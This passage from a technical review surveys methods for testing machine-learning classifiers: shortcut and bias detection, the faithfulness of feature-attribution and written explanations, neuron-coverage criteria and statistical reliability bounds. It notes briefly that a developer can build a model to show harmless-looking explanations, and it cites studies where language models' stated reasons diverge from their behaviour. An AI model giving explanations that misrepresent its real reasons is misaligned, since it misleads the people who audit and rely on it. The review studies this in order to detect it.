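UNMASK can find only patterns that fit in a line of code, such as word lists and length limits. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that it cannot detect when a classifier relies on a text's topic or writing style. They chose code because it always gives the same result for the same input. When they used Qwen3-32B to detect patterns instead, its results matched the code's 94% of the time overall, but only 85% for patterns with several conditions.

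Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, made the opposite choice. In their program, a language model describes possible influences in ordinary words, such as "writing formality". It then writes two versions of each input, one that strengthens the feature and one that removes it. The researchers tested seven language models released in 2025 on decisions about hiring, loans and university admissions. They counted the cases where only the version with the feature succeeded (*a*) and those where only the version without it did (*b*):

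effect = (*a* − *b*) / number of inputs

For Claude Sonnet 4, mentioning a minority religion in a loan application had an effect of 0.037 over 2,500 applications, meaning it helped in about 93 more cases than it hurt. The program also found effects of gender, ethnicity and the ability to speak Spanish. The researchers use "bias" to mean only a systematic shift, and leave people to decide whether a factor is inappropriate for the task.

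Other programs use simpler measures. *When Names Change Verdicts* (2026) changes irrelevant details and counts how often a language model's decision changes. It reports that decisions changed 5.8% of the time for signs of authority and 2.2% for demographic details. *BiasScope* (2026), which tests language models that judge other models' answers, accepts a suspected bias if the judge makes more errors on edited examples than on the originals. By that rule alone, an edit with no real effect would pass almost half the time by chance.

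Changing one feature at a time may also reveal less about newer models. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that the most advanced models are less and less affected by simple misleading cues, and that single changes miss influences that depend on a combination of features. Changing only one of two features that normally occur together can also produce implausible text.

UNMASK's confirmed results come only from BERT and RoBERTa, which date from 2018 and 2019. Ravuru and Srivastava chose them because an earlier study had established which shortcuts each one uses, which made the program's results easier to check. But these shortcuts were also easier to discover, because researchers have written about shared words and negation in these datasets since 2018, and GPT-4o's training data probably included some of those papers. Finding the same shortcuts again is therefore weak evidence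 that the program would find unknown ones in a new dataset.

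## Can the explanations themselves be relied on?

UNMASK tests a classifier by editing its inputs, so it doesn't need an explanation of each prediction. TOWER, TOKI and UntrustVul need an explanation and assess only the reasons it shows, but the classifier may have based the prediction on something else. The table shows the verdicts of an oracle that judges plausibility perfectly.

| | Displayed reasons are good | Displayed reasons are bad |
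|---|---|---|
| **Model's reasons are good** | Approves, correctly | Rejects, wrongly |
| **Model's reasons are bad** | Approves, wrongly | Rejects, correctly |

The two wrong verdicts come from the explanation, so better word embeddings or keyword lists would not prevent them. Suppose 50 of 1,000 correct predictions rest on a shortcut, and one explanation in ten shows the wrong kind of reasons. The oracle catches 45 of the 50 but also rejects 95 of the 950 sound predictions, so only 45 of its 140 warnings (32%) are right. Human labels based on the same explanations would not reveal these errors.

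These errors need not be accidental, since a developer can build a model to display harmless-looking explanations.

### The husky study

Early evidence was encouraging. In Ribeiro and colleagues' test of the classifier that labelled snowy pictures "wolf", about twice as many students named snow as a possible factor after seeing explanations as before.

The classifier got two of the ten pictures wrong, calling a wolf without snow a husky and a husky in snow a wolf. In each round, the students said whether they trusted the classifier, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. Three evaluators read the answers independently, and a majority decided whether each student had identified snow as something the classifier relied on.

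The shortcut was fairly easy to find. The two mistakes were clues to it, and nearly half of the students suspected it before seeing any explanations. The researchers had also chosen students who were likely to know about spurious correlations. No comparison group looked at the pictures a second time without explanations, so some of the students who suspected the snow only after seeing the explanations might have noticed it anyway.

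In an experiment from the same paper, LIME helped a simulated user choose the better of two classifiers. The researchers added ten artificial features that were more common in one class during training but equally common in both during the final test. The simulated user distrusted every artificial feature that appeared in the explanations. A real user would first have to recognise which features were bad.

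### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked whether explanations help when the user has no particular shortcut in mind. In their example, an engineer receives a network for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays. The network relies on a hospital's tag in the corner of the image, but nobody has told her about the tag.

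The researchers planted three shortcuts in hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background. In the hand X-rays, for example, they added the tag to the images of children who had not reached puberty.

They then checked that each network had learned its shortcut. They took images without the shortcut that the network assigned to other classes, added the shortcut, and measured the fraction that switched to the class associated with it. If 180 of 200 X-rays switched to "pre-puberty" when the tag was added, the score would be 0.90. The researchers called a network "spurious" if it scored above 0.85 for one of the shortcuts, and "normal" if it scored below 0.1 for all of them.

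The study covered heatmaps from four methods (LIME was not one of them), concept activation vectors, and a method that ranks training images by their influence on a prediction. Three measures compared the explanations:

- **Known shortcut:** on images with the shortcut, how closely does the spurious network's explanation match an ideal one that highlights only the shortcut?
- **Cause for concern:** on ordinary images, how similar are the explanations for the spurious and normal networks? If they are very similar, someone who looks only at ordinary images has no reason to worry.
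- **False alarm:** on images with the shortcut, how similar are the explanations for the two networks? If they are very similar, an explanation can point to a shortcut that the network ignores.

For heatmaps, the researchers measured visual similarity with a standard index called SSIM. They treated values of 0.2–0.4 as weak similarity and values above 0.75 as high.

The heatmaps and concept vectors could reveal the tag and the stripes when the researchers knew what to look for, but they worked less well for the blurred background. No method conclusively detected an unknown shortcut. Heatmaps also produced false alarms (the top right cell of the table above).

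In a separate experiment, 200 people rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog breed classifier, and gave their reasons. About half of them had trained a machine learning model before. The researchers warned only one of two groups about possible shortcuts. They compared a heatmap method, concept vectors, the ranking of training images, and predictions without explanations. None of the explanations helped the people who had not been warned. Concept vectors were the only explanations that helped the warned group, and only when the shortcuts were visible.

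This is stronger evidence than the husky study because it had more participants and a condition without explanations. But the cause-for-concern score can be high even when an explanation is faithful. On an X-ray without a tag, even the spurious network may use the bones, and a faithful heatmap would then highlight them. The engineer would need different images rather than a different explanation method. The false alarms are clearer evidence against the heatmaps, because the normal networks barely responded to the shortcuts.

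An automated oracle may also do better than a person who doesn't know what to look for. TOKI checks every important word against its keyword list, so it can reject "Posting" even if nobody suspects the headers. It still needs test inputs that contain the word and an explanation that gives the word enough importance. The results for images may not carry over to text. Adebayo and colleagues mention a similar experiment on text by Bastings and others, who found that how well an explanation method worked depended on the task, the shortcut and the dataset.

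In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Montero and colleagues (2022) replied that existing evaluations of this kind have serious weaknesses and that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown shortcuts. They noted that researchers have no generally agreed way of comparing explanation methods, proposed a measure that works for all types of explanation, and called for new techniques to use the information explanations contain.

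The reply is compatible with the user study's results, because explanations for a spurious and a normal network may differ in ways that a program can detect but a person overlooks. However, a tester usually has only one network and doesn't know which kind it is.

### What importance scores cannot guarantee

Experiments cover only the methods and shortcuts that researchers try. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a more general limit for methods with two properties:

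- **Completeness:** the importance scores for an input *x* add up to the difference between the model's output for *x* and its average output for a baseline. The baseline may be a black image, for example, or the training data.
- **Linearity:** if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature's score depends only on its own function.

In symbols, completeness requires

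Σ score_j = f(*x*) − average of f over the baseline

SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. People often use these methods' scores to infer how the output would change if a feature changed, but the scores may not contain that information. The table shows two invented classifiers whose output depends only on the strength of a watermark. The image has a watermark of strength 0.5, and the baseline is an image without one.

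| Watermark strength | Output of classifier A | Output of classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (baseline) | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.4 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 (the image) | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.50 |

The watermark's score is 0.30 − 0.30 = 0 for both classifiers. Classifier A's output does not depend on the watermark, but classifier B's output changes sharply with small changes in it. A positive score can also mislead, because the output may rise between the baseline and the image and then fall if the feature increases further.

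Bilodeau and colleagues show that this problem is general. A user might want to know whether a model is sensitive to small changes in a feature, or whether increasing the feature raises or lowers the output. No rule for reading complete and linear scores can guarantee a better answer than a coin flip. The proof makes these assumptions:

- The feature can vary over a continuous range around its current value.
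- The baseline includes values outside the range of changes that the user is asking about.
- The type of model is flexible enough to represent many functions made of straight pieces, as neural networks of reasonable size are.

To be guaranteed, the rule has to work for every model of that type, including odd ones like classifier B. Classifiers trained on real data could be less odd. The researchers partly answer this objection by showing that the methods can also fail on average over a set of simple polynomial models, and in experiments on eight standard datasets.

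The theorem applies less directly to TOWER and TOKI, which use LIME. Bilodeau and colleagues group LIME with the methods that approximate a model near one input. Those methods have a different weakness, which is that their scores may not hold for larger changes. The theorem also concerns features with many possible values, whereas a word is either present or absent. In the example, a score of 0 correctly indicates that removing the watermark completely would leave both outputs at 0.30.

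When features interact, an explanation can mislead even about the effect of removing one of them. SHAP averages a feature's effect over the orders in which the features could be added. Suppose adding "Posting" to an empty text raises the probability of "atheism" by 0.4, but adding it to a text that contains "Host" lowers the probability by 0.4. In a text with just these two words, "Posting" gets a score of 0, although deleting it would raise the probability by 0.4.

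A later paper, *Sum-of-Parts* (2023), argues that the difficulty goes further than Bilodeau and colleagues showed. It presents an impossibility result for very simple functions with only one group of correlated features. It also has a positive result for methods that score groups of features together, which could help with phrases such as "not good".

According to Bilodeau and colleagues, most methods still work for linear models, and the gradient correctly describes the effect of an infinitesimally small change. For other cases, they recommend running the model many times with the feature changed. Two extra runs, at strengths of 0.4 and 0.6, would distinguish classifiers A and B. This is the same approach as editing out a suspected shortcut, and the tester must decide which changes matter.

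### When explanation methods disagree

Different explanation methods can give different reasons for the same prediction. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) reports that 84% of the practitioners interviewed encountered this in their daily work. In 86% of responses to an online study, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know how to resolve the disagreement.

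A small disagreement between explanation methods can reverse an oracle's verdict. Suppose a classifier correctly labels a post "atheism". One method gives "Posting" an importance of 0.30 and the religious words a total of 0.25, while another gives 0.20 and 0.35. TOKI compares the two values, so it would reject the prediction with the first set of scores and approve it with the second. A tester who chose the more sensible-looking explanation would approve the prediction, and would miss the classifier's reliance on "Posting" if the first set was more accurate.

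*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the classifier so that different explanation methods agree about it, with a setting that controls how much agreement to aim for. This would make an oracle's verdicts depend less on the choice of method. But methods that agree can still be unfaithful, because they can make the same mistake. A tester also can't use this approach on an existing classifier, since it involves training a new one.

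### Testing explanations with planted shortcuts

Researchers who plant a shortcut know what a faithful explanation should reveal. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, trained a network to distinguish sheep from cows after adding a red square to the bottom right corner of the sheep training images. The test images had no square, and the network often mistook the sheep in them for cows. For one such mistake, the heatmap method Grad-CAM mainly highlighted the sheep. It could not have highlighted the cause, the red square, because the square was not in the test image.

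The same thing can happen with correct predictions, the ones trustworthiness oracles examine. A heatmap can highlight only what is in the image, so if the network recognises a cow by the absence of a red square, the heatmap may well highlight the cow. An oracle would then classify the prediction as trustworthy. LIME has the same limitation with text, because it removes words from the text but never adds any. It could not show that a classifier labelled a post "Christianity" because the post lacked the word "Posting".

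Bacha and George therefore looked for the cause in the training images. For each image, they computed a gradient, which describes how a small change to the network's parameters would affect its error on that image. They then compared the gradients for the test image and a training image:

similarity = cos(gradient for test image, gradient for training image)

A positive value means that learning from the training image reduces the error on the test image, and a negative value means that it increases the error. Their program then works out which pixels of the training image most affect the similarity. For the misclassified sheep, the most influential training images were sheep with red squares, and the heatmaps highlighted the squares.

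In a second experiment, the researchers put a coloured patch on between 0% and 100% of the training images of dogs, and tested the network on ships with the same patch. As the share of dogs with a patch rose, the network misclassified more of these ships, and more of the highest-scoring pixels fell inside the patch. This trend is based on only five test images for each share.

In a larger check of whether the highlighted pixels mattered, the researchers took 1,000 pairs of training and test images and trained the network for one more step on only some of the training image's pixels. With the top 20% of pixels, the error measure for the test image fell by 0.16 more than with a random 20% (95% confidence interval 0.11–0.21). With 70% of the pixels, the advantage was too small to distinguish from chance.

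This technique requires access to the training data and the network's internals. Someone also has to recognise that a red square is irrelevant to sheep. Bacha and George mention an older and more basic problem with heatmaps. Some methods give similar results even after researchers replace the network's parameters with random ones, so their heatmaps can't faithfully show what the network has learned.

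Tokas, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Hide and Seek*, tested explanations that score concepts such as smiling or blond hair. Their program uses a separate model, which matches images with text, to find 50 pictures that show the concept best. It locates the concept in each picture, hides that region, and measures

score = probability for the original picture − probability for the altered picture

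If hiding a smile lowers the probability of "male" from 0.80 to 0.65, the score for that picture is 0.15. The program averages the scores over the pictures and divides the average by the scores' standard deviation, which gives less weight to concepts whose scores vary widely.

To plant a shortcut, the researchers added a block of colour to the training images, with a different colour for each class. They trained classifiers with the block on 0% to 100% of the images, in steps of 10%. They measured a classifier's reliance on the block by how much less accurate it was on images without one. As reliance grows, a faithful method should give lower scores to the real concepts. The table shows how closely the average scores followed this pattern, where 1 would be a perfect match. PCBM trains a second model to imitate the classifier using only concepts, and its three versions recognise the concepts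 in different ways.

| Method | Faces | Objects and scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Hide and Seek | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Concept activation vectors | 0.27 | −0.42 |
| PCBM (ResNet-18) | −0.84 | −0.28 |
| PCBM (CLIP) | 0.71 | −0.62 |
| PCBM (SigLIP) | 0.66 | −0.63 |

Only Hide and Seek tracked the growing reliance in both collections. It did not score the shortcut itself, because the coloured block was not among the concepts, and this makes the result less useful in practice. The researchers could see the scores fall because they had 11 versions of each classifier, but a tester with only one would not know whether its scores were unusually low.

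Tokas and colleagues also compared the scores with reference values for each concept. The rank correlations for Hide and Seek were 0.42–0.62 for faces and 0.26–0.34 for objects and scenes. These were higher than for the other methods, but many concepts were still in the wrong order. The researchers also obtained the reference values by hiding regions, which may favour their method. They ran the shortcut experiment partly to address this. Hide and Seek can't test concepts that have no location in the picture, such as lighting.

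### Explanations in words

A language model can classify an input and write out its reasons. A tester can then check these reasons as ordinary sentences, but they may not be the ones that led to the classification.

A technique from 2025 called explanation-driven counterfactual testing treats the written explanation as a hypothesis. It works with models that answer questions about pictures:

1. Ask the model a question about a picture and record its answer and explanation.
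2. Extract the visual details that the explanation mentions.
3. Use an image generator to change those details.
4. Ask again, and use a language model to help score how consistently the answer and the explanation changed.

Suppose a model's answer is that it is raining, and its explanation is that people are carrying umbrellas. The program removes the umbrellas and checks whether the answer changes. Tests on 120 questions found substantial gaps between explanations and behaviour in several models. But an unchanged answer doesn't prove that the explanation was unfaithful, because if the street is also wet, a model that did use the umbrellas could reasonably give the same answer without them.

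Süss (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion in *Faithfulness of Natural Language Explanations for Vision Language Models*. Süss automatically removed objects from pictures and tested seven models on whether a picture supports a sentence. The models' explanations were generally faithful, but unfaithful cases kept appearing, and every evaluation of this kind depends on its task and scoring rule. Explanations were more faithful when the model answered first and explained afterwards, which is somewhat surprising because an explanation written first can influence the answer.

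Shailya, Rajpal and colleagues (2025), in *LExT*, scored the plausibility and faithfulness of medical explanations by six language models. They combined the two scores into one:

LExT = (P + F) / 2 − (P − F)² / (2(P + F))

This simplifies to 2PF / (P + F), the harmonic mean, which is low if either score is low. For example, Gemma scored 0.79 for plausibility and 0.23 for faithfulness on questions about pain treatment. The harmonic mean of these scores is 0.36, while their ordinary average is 0.51.

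| Model | Plausibility, pain treatment | Faithfulness, pain treatment | Plausibility, research questions | Faithfulness, research questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biomistral | 0.77 | 0.24 | 0.68 | 0.21 |
| Meditron | 0.66 | 0.19 | 0.64 | 0.18 |
| MMed-Llama3 | 0.77 | 0.32 | 0.73 | 0.40 |
| Llama 3 | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.42 |
| Gemma | 0.79 | 0.23 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| Phi-3.5 | 0.71 | 0.20 | 0.63 | 0.28 |

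Gemma's explanations were the most plausible on both sets of questions, but they were almost three times as faithful on one set as on the other. Someone who judged the explanations by plausibility would have missed this difference.

The plausibility scores should be read with caution. Half of the score measures how similar an explanation is to an expert's, and the other half measures how consistent the model is when it gets the same question again or a paraphrase. A model that always repeated the same irrelevant sentence could therefore get about 0.5 for plausibility. Every model scored at least 0.96 for consistency, which contributed nearly 0.5 to each plausibility score.

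The faithfulness score is supposed to average three tests:

- Does the explanation answer questions that a larger model derives from it?
- Does the model change its answer if the larger model rewrites the explanation to support the opposite one?
- Does the model answer "unknown" after the program removes the words that the model called essential?

None of these tests examines how the model reached its original answer. A model that accepts whatever it reads would do well on the rewritten explanations. Shailya and colleagues note that Meditron benefited from its tendency to answer "unknown" by default. The published faithfulness scores also don't match their description, because 11 of the 12 equal the average of only the last two tests. The figures are better evidence that plausible explanations can fail other checks than they are of how faithful each model is.

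### Checking explanations against exact answers

In *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking*, Gross and Spieker (2026) tested language models that explain the choices of another program, such as one that moves a character across a slippery grid. They used problems with exact answers, so they did not need approximate scores. Any explanation of a move depends on facts about the game, for instance that moving right is the safest option.

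Probabilistic model checking can compute these facts from a complete description of the game. It works through every possible state and finds, for example, the exact probability of reaching the goal after each move. If the best probability is 0.8 after moving right and 0.5 after moving down, a language model that names "down" as the better move fails the test. Other questions cover whether a position is a dead end or which of two positions is safer.

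The researchers used seven small problems, including puzzles, scheduling and control of the water level behind a dam. They chose up to 20 of the hardest cases for each type of question. Qwen3.5 passed 85% of the tests on average and Gemma 4 31B passed 70%. The much smaller Gemma 3 1B passed 43%, compared with 51% for random answers.

The last result is less certain than it looks. In four of the seven problems, every score on two types of question was either 0 or 1, which suggests there were very few cases to test. Without these two types, the published scores average about 0.49 for Gemma 3 1B and 0.47 for random answers, so the small model probably did little better than guessing.

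The verdicts are reliable because the tests have exact answers, but the tests measure whether a language model understands the game, so a model could pass all of them and still give the wrong reason for a particular move. Gross and Spieker therefore treat passing as a necessary condition for faithful explanations. Their method also requires a complete formal description of the problem, which nobody has for tasks like classifying reviews or detecting disease.

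### Language models as judges of plausibility

A language model could also replace TOKI's keyword list and judge the displayed reasons. Unlike the list, it could take context into account, but an unfaithful explanation would still mislead it.

The evidence on how well language models judge plausibility is mostly indirect. Wang and colleagues found that even the best language model judges did not closely match people on the simpler question of whether an edit had changed a text's class. Gross and Spieker describe both human studies and language model judges as approximate references for grading explanations.

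Simpler automatic judges can fail badly. LExT's first measure of plausibility was the cosine similarity between the embeddings of a model's explanation and an expert's. In one example, the expert explained that doctors often recommend morphine for acute pain after a certain type of heart attack. The uninformative phrase "I have compiled the results of my search as follows:" scored 0.60 against this explanation, and a blank answer scored 0.31. In another example, a garbled text that mentioned software and a chat session scored 0.88 against an explanation about broken ribs.

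Shailya and colleagues corrected for this by multiplying the similarity by a weight based on shared medical terms:

weight = (share of the explanation's medical terms that the expert also used)^0.2

The garbled text shared no terms with the expert's, so its score fell to zero. But if only one medical term in ten matches, the weight is still 0.63, so an explanation can keep most of its score even when most of its reasons differ from the expert's.

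A language model should recognise such nonsense more easily, but it also has to know the subject. The models in Gross and Spieker's tests often got facts about small puzzles wrong. A language model with similar gaps in its knowledge of medicine or software could approve a false explanation because it sounds right, or reject a good one that it doesn't understand.

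## When has a classifier been tested enough?

A program can check thousands of predictions overnight, so a tester needs a rule for when to stop. Some rules set a coverage target, the share of the model's internal behaviour or of a defined range of inputs that the tests must exercise. Others use statistics to estimate how high the failure rate in use could still be, given the tests so far. Coverage is easy to measure but only weakly linked to real faults. Statistical testing supports a precise claim about the failure rate, but only for inputs like those in the sample.

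### Neuron coverage and surprise adequacy

Developers of ordinary software often measure code coverage, the share of a program's lines that their tests run. This is of little use for a neural network, because almost every input runs the same code and only the numbers change. When Pei and colleagues gave several networks ten random test inputs, the inputs ran all of the code but activated less than 34% of the neurons. In DeepXplore, their tool for finding inputs on which networks disagree, they therefore used neuron coverage:

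neuron coverage = neurons whose output exceeds a threshold in at least one test / all neurons

For example, a tiny network might sort posts into atheism and Christianity using three inner neurons. Neuron A outputs 1 if the post contains "Posting". Neuron B outputs 0.4 for "God" plus 0.4 for "church". Neuron C outputs 0.9 for "church". The network predicts atheism if A is above 0.5 and Christianity otherwise, so it ignores B and C. A neuron counts as covered if a test input pushes its output above 0.5.

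| Words in the post | Correct class | A | B | C | Coverage so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posting, God | Atheism | 1 | 0.4 | 0 | 33% |
| God | Christianity | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 33% |
| God, church | Christianity | 0 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 100% |
| Posting, church | Christianity | 1 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 100% |

After three posts, coverage is complete and every prediction is right. A tester who stopped there would never try the fourth post, which the network gets wrong. The fourth post adds no coverage because A and C have both been active before, though never together.

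Surprise adequacy measures how far the neurons' outputs for a new input are from their outputs for the training examples. A simple version uses the distance to the nearest training example. If the training data contains posts like the first three, those posts have a surprise of 0, and the fourth has a surprise of 0.9. Surprise coverage divides the range of surprise values into intervals and measures the percentage that contain at least one test. With five intervals between 0 and 1, the first three posts cover 20%, and the fourth raises this to 40%.

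Surprise coverage therefore increases when the tester adds the post that exposes the shortcut. But someone has to supply that post, and a page of random characters could be just as surprising.

Researchers have proposed many other criteria. Some divide each neuron's range of outputs into sections and count the sections that the tests reach, or count outputs outside the range seen in training. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* describes others that follow the neurons that matter to a decision through several layers.

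### Does higher coverage find more faults?

Harel-Canada and colleagues examined neuron coverage in their 2020 paper, *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* According to *D-Score* (2023), such evaluations found that higher neuron coverage led to fewer detected defects, less natural inputs and more biased predictions.

The answer depends partly on what counts as a fault. Many researchers validated their criteria with adversarial inputs, which are altered slightly to make the classifier fail. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) reports that coverage correlated with the number of such inputs in a test set. But several studies found no significant correlation between coverage and the number of misclassified natural inputs.

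A later re-examination, *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), found slightly more support for coverage. Using a larger model and sharper images, it confirmed that coverage-guided searches were less effective than searches that follow the network's gradients. But retraining on the failures from gradient searches did not repair the defects found by coverage searches. The two searches apparently expose different weaknesses, so a developer could have a reason to run both.

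In 2023, Yuan and colleagues tried to improve on the older criteria with NLC, which has no threshold and adds up the variances and covariances of the neurons' outputs. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues argue in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (2026) that developers can't use NLC to decide when to stop testing. Suppose two tests give a neuron outputs of 10 and −10, for a variance of 100. Two more tests with outputs of 5 and −5 reduce the variance to 62.5, so adding tests has lowered coverage.

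Yuan and colleagues ignore any test that lowers the value, but this makes the final value depend on the order of the tests. In the example, it is 100 if the larger outputs come first and 62.5 if the smaller ones do. In experiments, changing the order lowered NLC by up to 10.42%. NLC also has no maximum, so there is no value that represents 100% coverage.

Kim and colleagues also reject the idea that a good criterion must give higher values to tests that cause failures, since in ordinary software a single test that triggers a bug usually covers less code than a full test suite that triggers none. This is a fair defence of coverage as a measure of breadth, but it doesn't justify treating high coverage as a sign that few faults remain.

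Most of this work concerned image classifiers. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) tested the criteria on language models, including BERT, T5 and Llama-2, in *Antidote or Placebo?*. They started with 5,000 texts that a model handled correctly and made two altered versions of each, one that left the prediction unchanged and one that made it wrong. If coverage responds to errors, the second set should increase it clearly more than the first. The table shows the average increase in percentage points. "Boundary coverage" counts neuron outputs outside the range seen in training.

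| Type of model | Neuron coverage, harmless edits | Neuron coverage, errors | Boundary coverage, harmless edits | Boundary coverage, errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder (such as Llama-2) | 1.9 | 4.1 | 21.6 | 22.1 |
| Encoder (such as BERT) | 2.4 | 2.6 | 19.3 | 19.8 |
| Both (such as T5) | 2.8 | 3.0 | 20.8 | 19.9 |

Almost all the extra coverage came from the texts being new, whether or not the model got them wrong. Across all criteria and models, texts that caused errors added only 0.2–0.3 percentage points more coverage than harmless edits, depending on which of the paper's figures one uses. Many of these differences were statistically significant, so they are probably real but too small to be useful. With a low threshold, the original texts already activated every neuron in BERT, so new texts could not increase coverage.

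Coverage did better as a measure of variety, ranking more and less diverse test sets in the expected order in 26 of 33 cases. Ren and colleagues recommend using coverage only alongside other methods. A tester can reasonably take low coverage as a sign that the tests are too similar, but high coverage is not a reason to stop testing.

### Covering combinations of conditions

A tester can also measure coverage of the conditions a classifier will face, such as blur, darkness or typing errors. Conditions can interact, so a program that finds lane markings in foggy pictures and in blurred ones may still fail when a picture is both foggy and blurred. But the number of combinations grows quickly. Three conditions with six levels of severity each (including "none") give 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 combinations.

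*TestifAI* (Arif, Hartung and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that runs some of the combinations and predicts the scores for the rest. For each combination it runs, the program applies the changes to the test inputs and measures the share that the classifier still classifies correctly. It does this for the 91 combinations with at most two active conditions, then uses the results to train a random forest, a model that averages the predictions of many decision trees, to predict the scores for the other 125.

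TestifAI uses a random forest to estimate a classifier's accuracy under combined conditions, because real conditions often don't act independently. If they did, multiplying the accuracies for each condition would be enough. A classifier that gets 90% right with blur, 80% with high contrast and 70% with a change of scale would get about 50% right with all three (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7).

Arif and colleagues tried the program on handwritten digits, small photographs, street scenes, traffic signs and pairs of questions. They report that over 90% of the scores were within 0.1 of the true value, but that figure includes the 91 combinations used for training, where errors should be small. If all the larger errors were among the 125 predicted combinations, about one in six of those predictions could be off by more than 0.1. The random forest was not trained on any of the 27 combinations in which all three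 conditions were at severity 3 or higher. For those combinations, the average score for each task was off by at most 0.109.

Skipping the 125 combinations reduced the number of classifier runs by 58%. Stopping tests early raised the reduction to between 62% and 83% for every task except the question pairs. TestifAI runs inputs in batches of 100 and stops once accuracy changes by less than 0.005 from batch to batch. Accuracy on 100 inputs moves in steps of 0.01, so testing effectively continues until several batches in a row have identical scores. A classifier that made no mistakes would meet this rule after about 400 inputs, which is enough for a rough average but not to rule out rare failures.

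Testers must choose the conditions themselves, and TestifAI can't suggest ones they missed. It can predict how much the changes degrade the inputs, so that testers can exclude unrealistic combinations, but Arif and colleagues found that some pictures were recognisable while others with the same quality score were not. Because TestifAI measures only whether predictions are right, it can also miss a classifier's reliance on a shortcut that still works after the changes. For example, a classifier that identifies wolves by the snow around them could still be right about blurred photographs, because the snow remains visible.

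TestifAI's overall score also weights every combination equally, so it would match accuracy in use only if heavy fog with severe blur were as common as clear weather.

### How many tests without a failure?

Statistical testing starts from the operational profile, the distribution of inputs the system will receive in use. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021) defines reliability as the probability of misclassifying the next input from this profile. In a trustworthiness test, a failure can be a wrong prediction or a correct one made for bad reasons.

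Suppose the true failure rate is λ, and a tester draws *n* inputs independently from the profile. The probability that all of them pass is

(1 − λ)ⁿ

To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after *n* passes, set this probability to 5% and solve for λ. For small λ, (1 − λ)ⁿ is close to exp(−*n*λ), so

λ ≈ −ln(0.05) / *n* ≈ 3 / *n*

After 300 tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 3/300, or 1%, and after 3,000 it is 0.1%. If the failure rate were above 1%, fewer than one in 20 samples of 300 tests would contain no failures, but the actual rate could be lower than 1%. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, so the tester would need about 474 tests instead of 300 to claim a 1% bound.

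These numbers are manageable for a classifier that sorts email, but a safety-critical use may need a failure rate below one in a million, and demonstrating that would take 3 million tests without a failure. At about 100 seconds per prediction, TOKI would need 83 hours on one machine for 3,000 tests and more than nine years for 3 million.

The calculation assumes that the inputs are independent and come from the profile. Held-out data often doesn't meet this condition. Zhao and colleagues point out that developers usually collect balanced data, with enough examples of every class, even though some classes may be rare in use. Generated inputs are even further from meeting it. If a program makes 3,000 images by altering ten photographs, the tester learns a lot about those ten scenes but little about others. Search tools such as DeepXplore are also designed to find failures, so the share of their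 inputs that fail doesn't measure how often failures will occur in use.

Selected inputs can still give a fair estimate if the tester knows how common each type is. Suppose a classifier has low confidence on 10% of inputs in use. A tester checks 100 of these and finds 20 failures, then checks 100 of the others and finds one. The raw failure rate is 21/200, or 10.5%, but the estimate for use is

0.10 × 20% + 0.90 × 1% = 2.9%

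Nobody can calculate such weights for most generated images, because nobody knows how often anything like them will occur.

### Combining robustness with the operational profile

Zhao and colleagues tried to get more information from each labelled example by also testing the inputs around it. Their method has four steps:

1. Divide the space of possible inputs into cells so small that all the inputs in a cell should have the same correct class.
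2. Estimate the probability that an input in use will fall in each cell.
3. Run the classifier on random inputs from each cell and measure the share it gets wrong.
4. Multiply each cell's failure rate by its probability and add up the results.

The example below has only three cells, with invented numbers.

| Cell | Probability in use | Failure rate | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common inputs | 0.70 | 0.1% | 0.07% |
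| Less common inputs | 0.25 | 1% | 0.25% |
| Rare inputs | 0.05 | 20% | 1.00% |

The estimated failure rate in use is 1.32%, although a plain average of the three cells would give 7%. Zhao and colleagues note that a classifier that answers "dog" to everything is perfectly robust but completely unreliable, so the method compares predictions with the correct class, not just with each other.

The first step relies on the finding that examples of different classes in real image collections are usually at least some minimum distance apart, so cells smaller than this distance should not contain two classes. If a cell contains a labelled example, the other inputs in it get the same label. Otherwise, the method takes a vote among the classifier's own predictions for that cell, which assumes the classifier is mostly right there.

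This assumption may explain an odd result in the main example, where a classifier sorted points in a square into two classes and the researchers divided the square into 62,500 cells. The method estimated a failure rate of 0.49%, but the classifier misclassified 1.80% of ordinary test points. If those points came from the operational profile, their error rate should be close to the true failure rate. If the classifier was wrong throughout an empty cell, its wrong label would win the vote there, and the method would count no failures.

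The confidence bound for this example is also doubtful. Zhao and colleagues give a 97.5% upper bound of 0.4899%, barely above the estimate. This bound matches their formula only if the number they list as the variance is really a standard deviation. If it is a variance, the bound should be about 0.88%.

Images have far too many possible cells to test, so the researchers used a network to compress each image into 8 or 16 numbers and tested only the cells most likely to occur in use. For handwritten digits, the estimated failure rate was 3.7%, compared with an ordinary test error of 2.4%. For small photographs, it was 23.4%, compared with 8.5%. These estimates have no confidence bounds. At 6.74 seconds a cell, testing the 23,000 cells for photographs would take about 43 hours.

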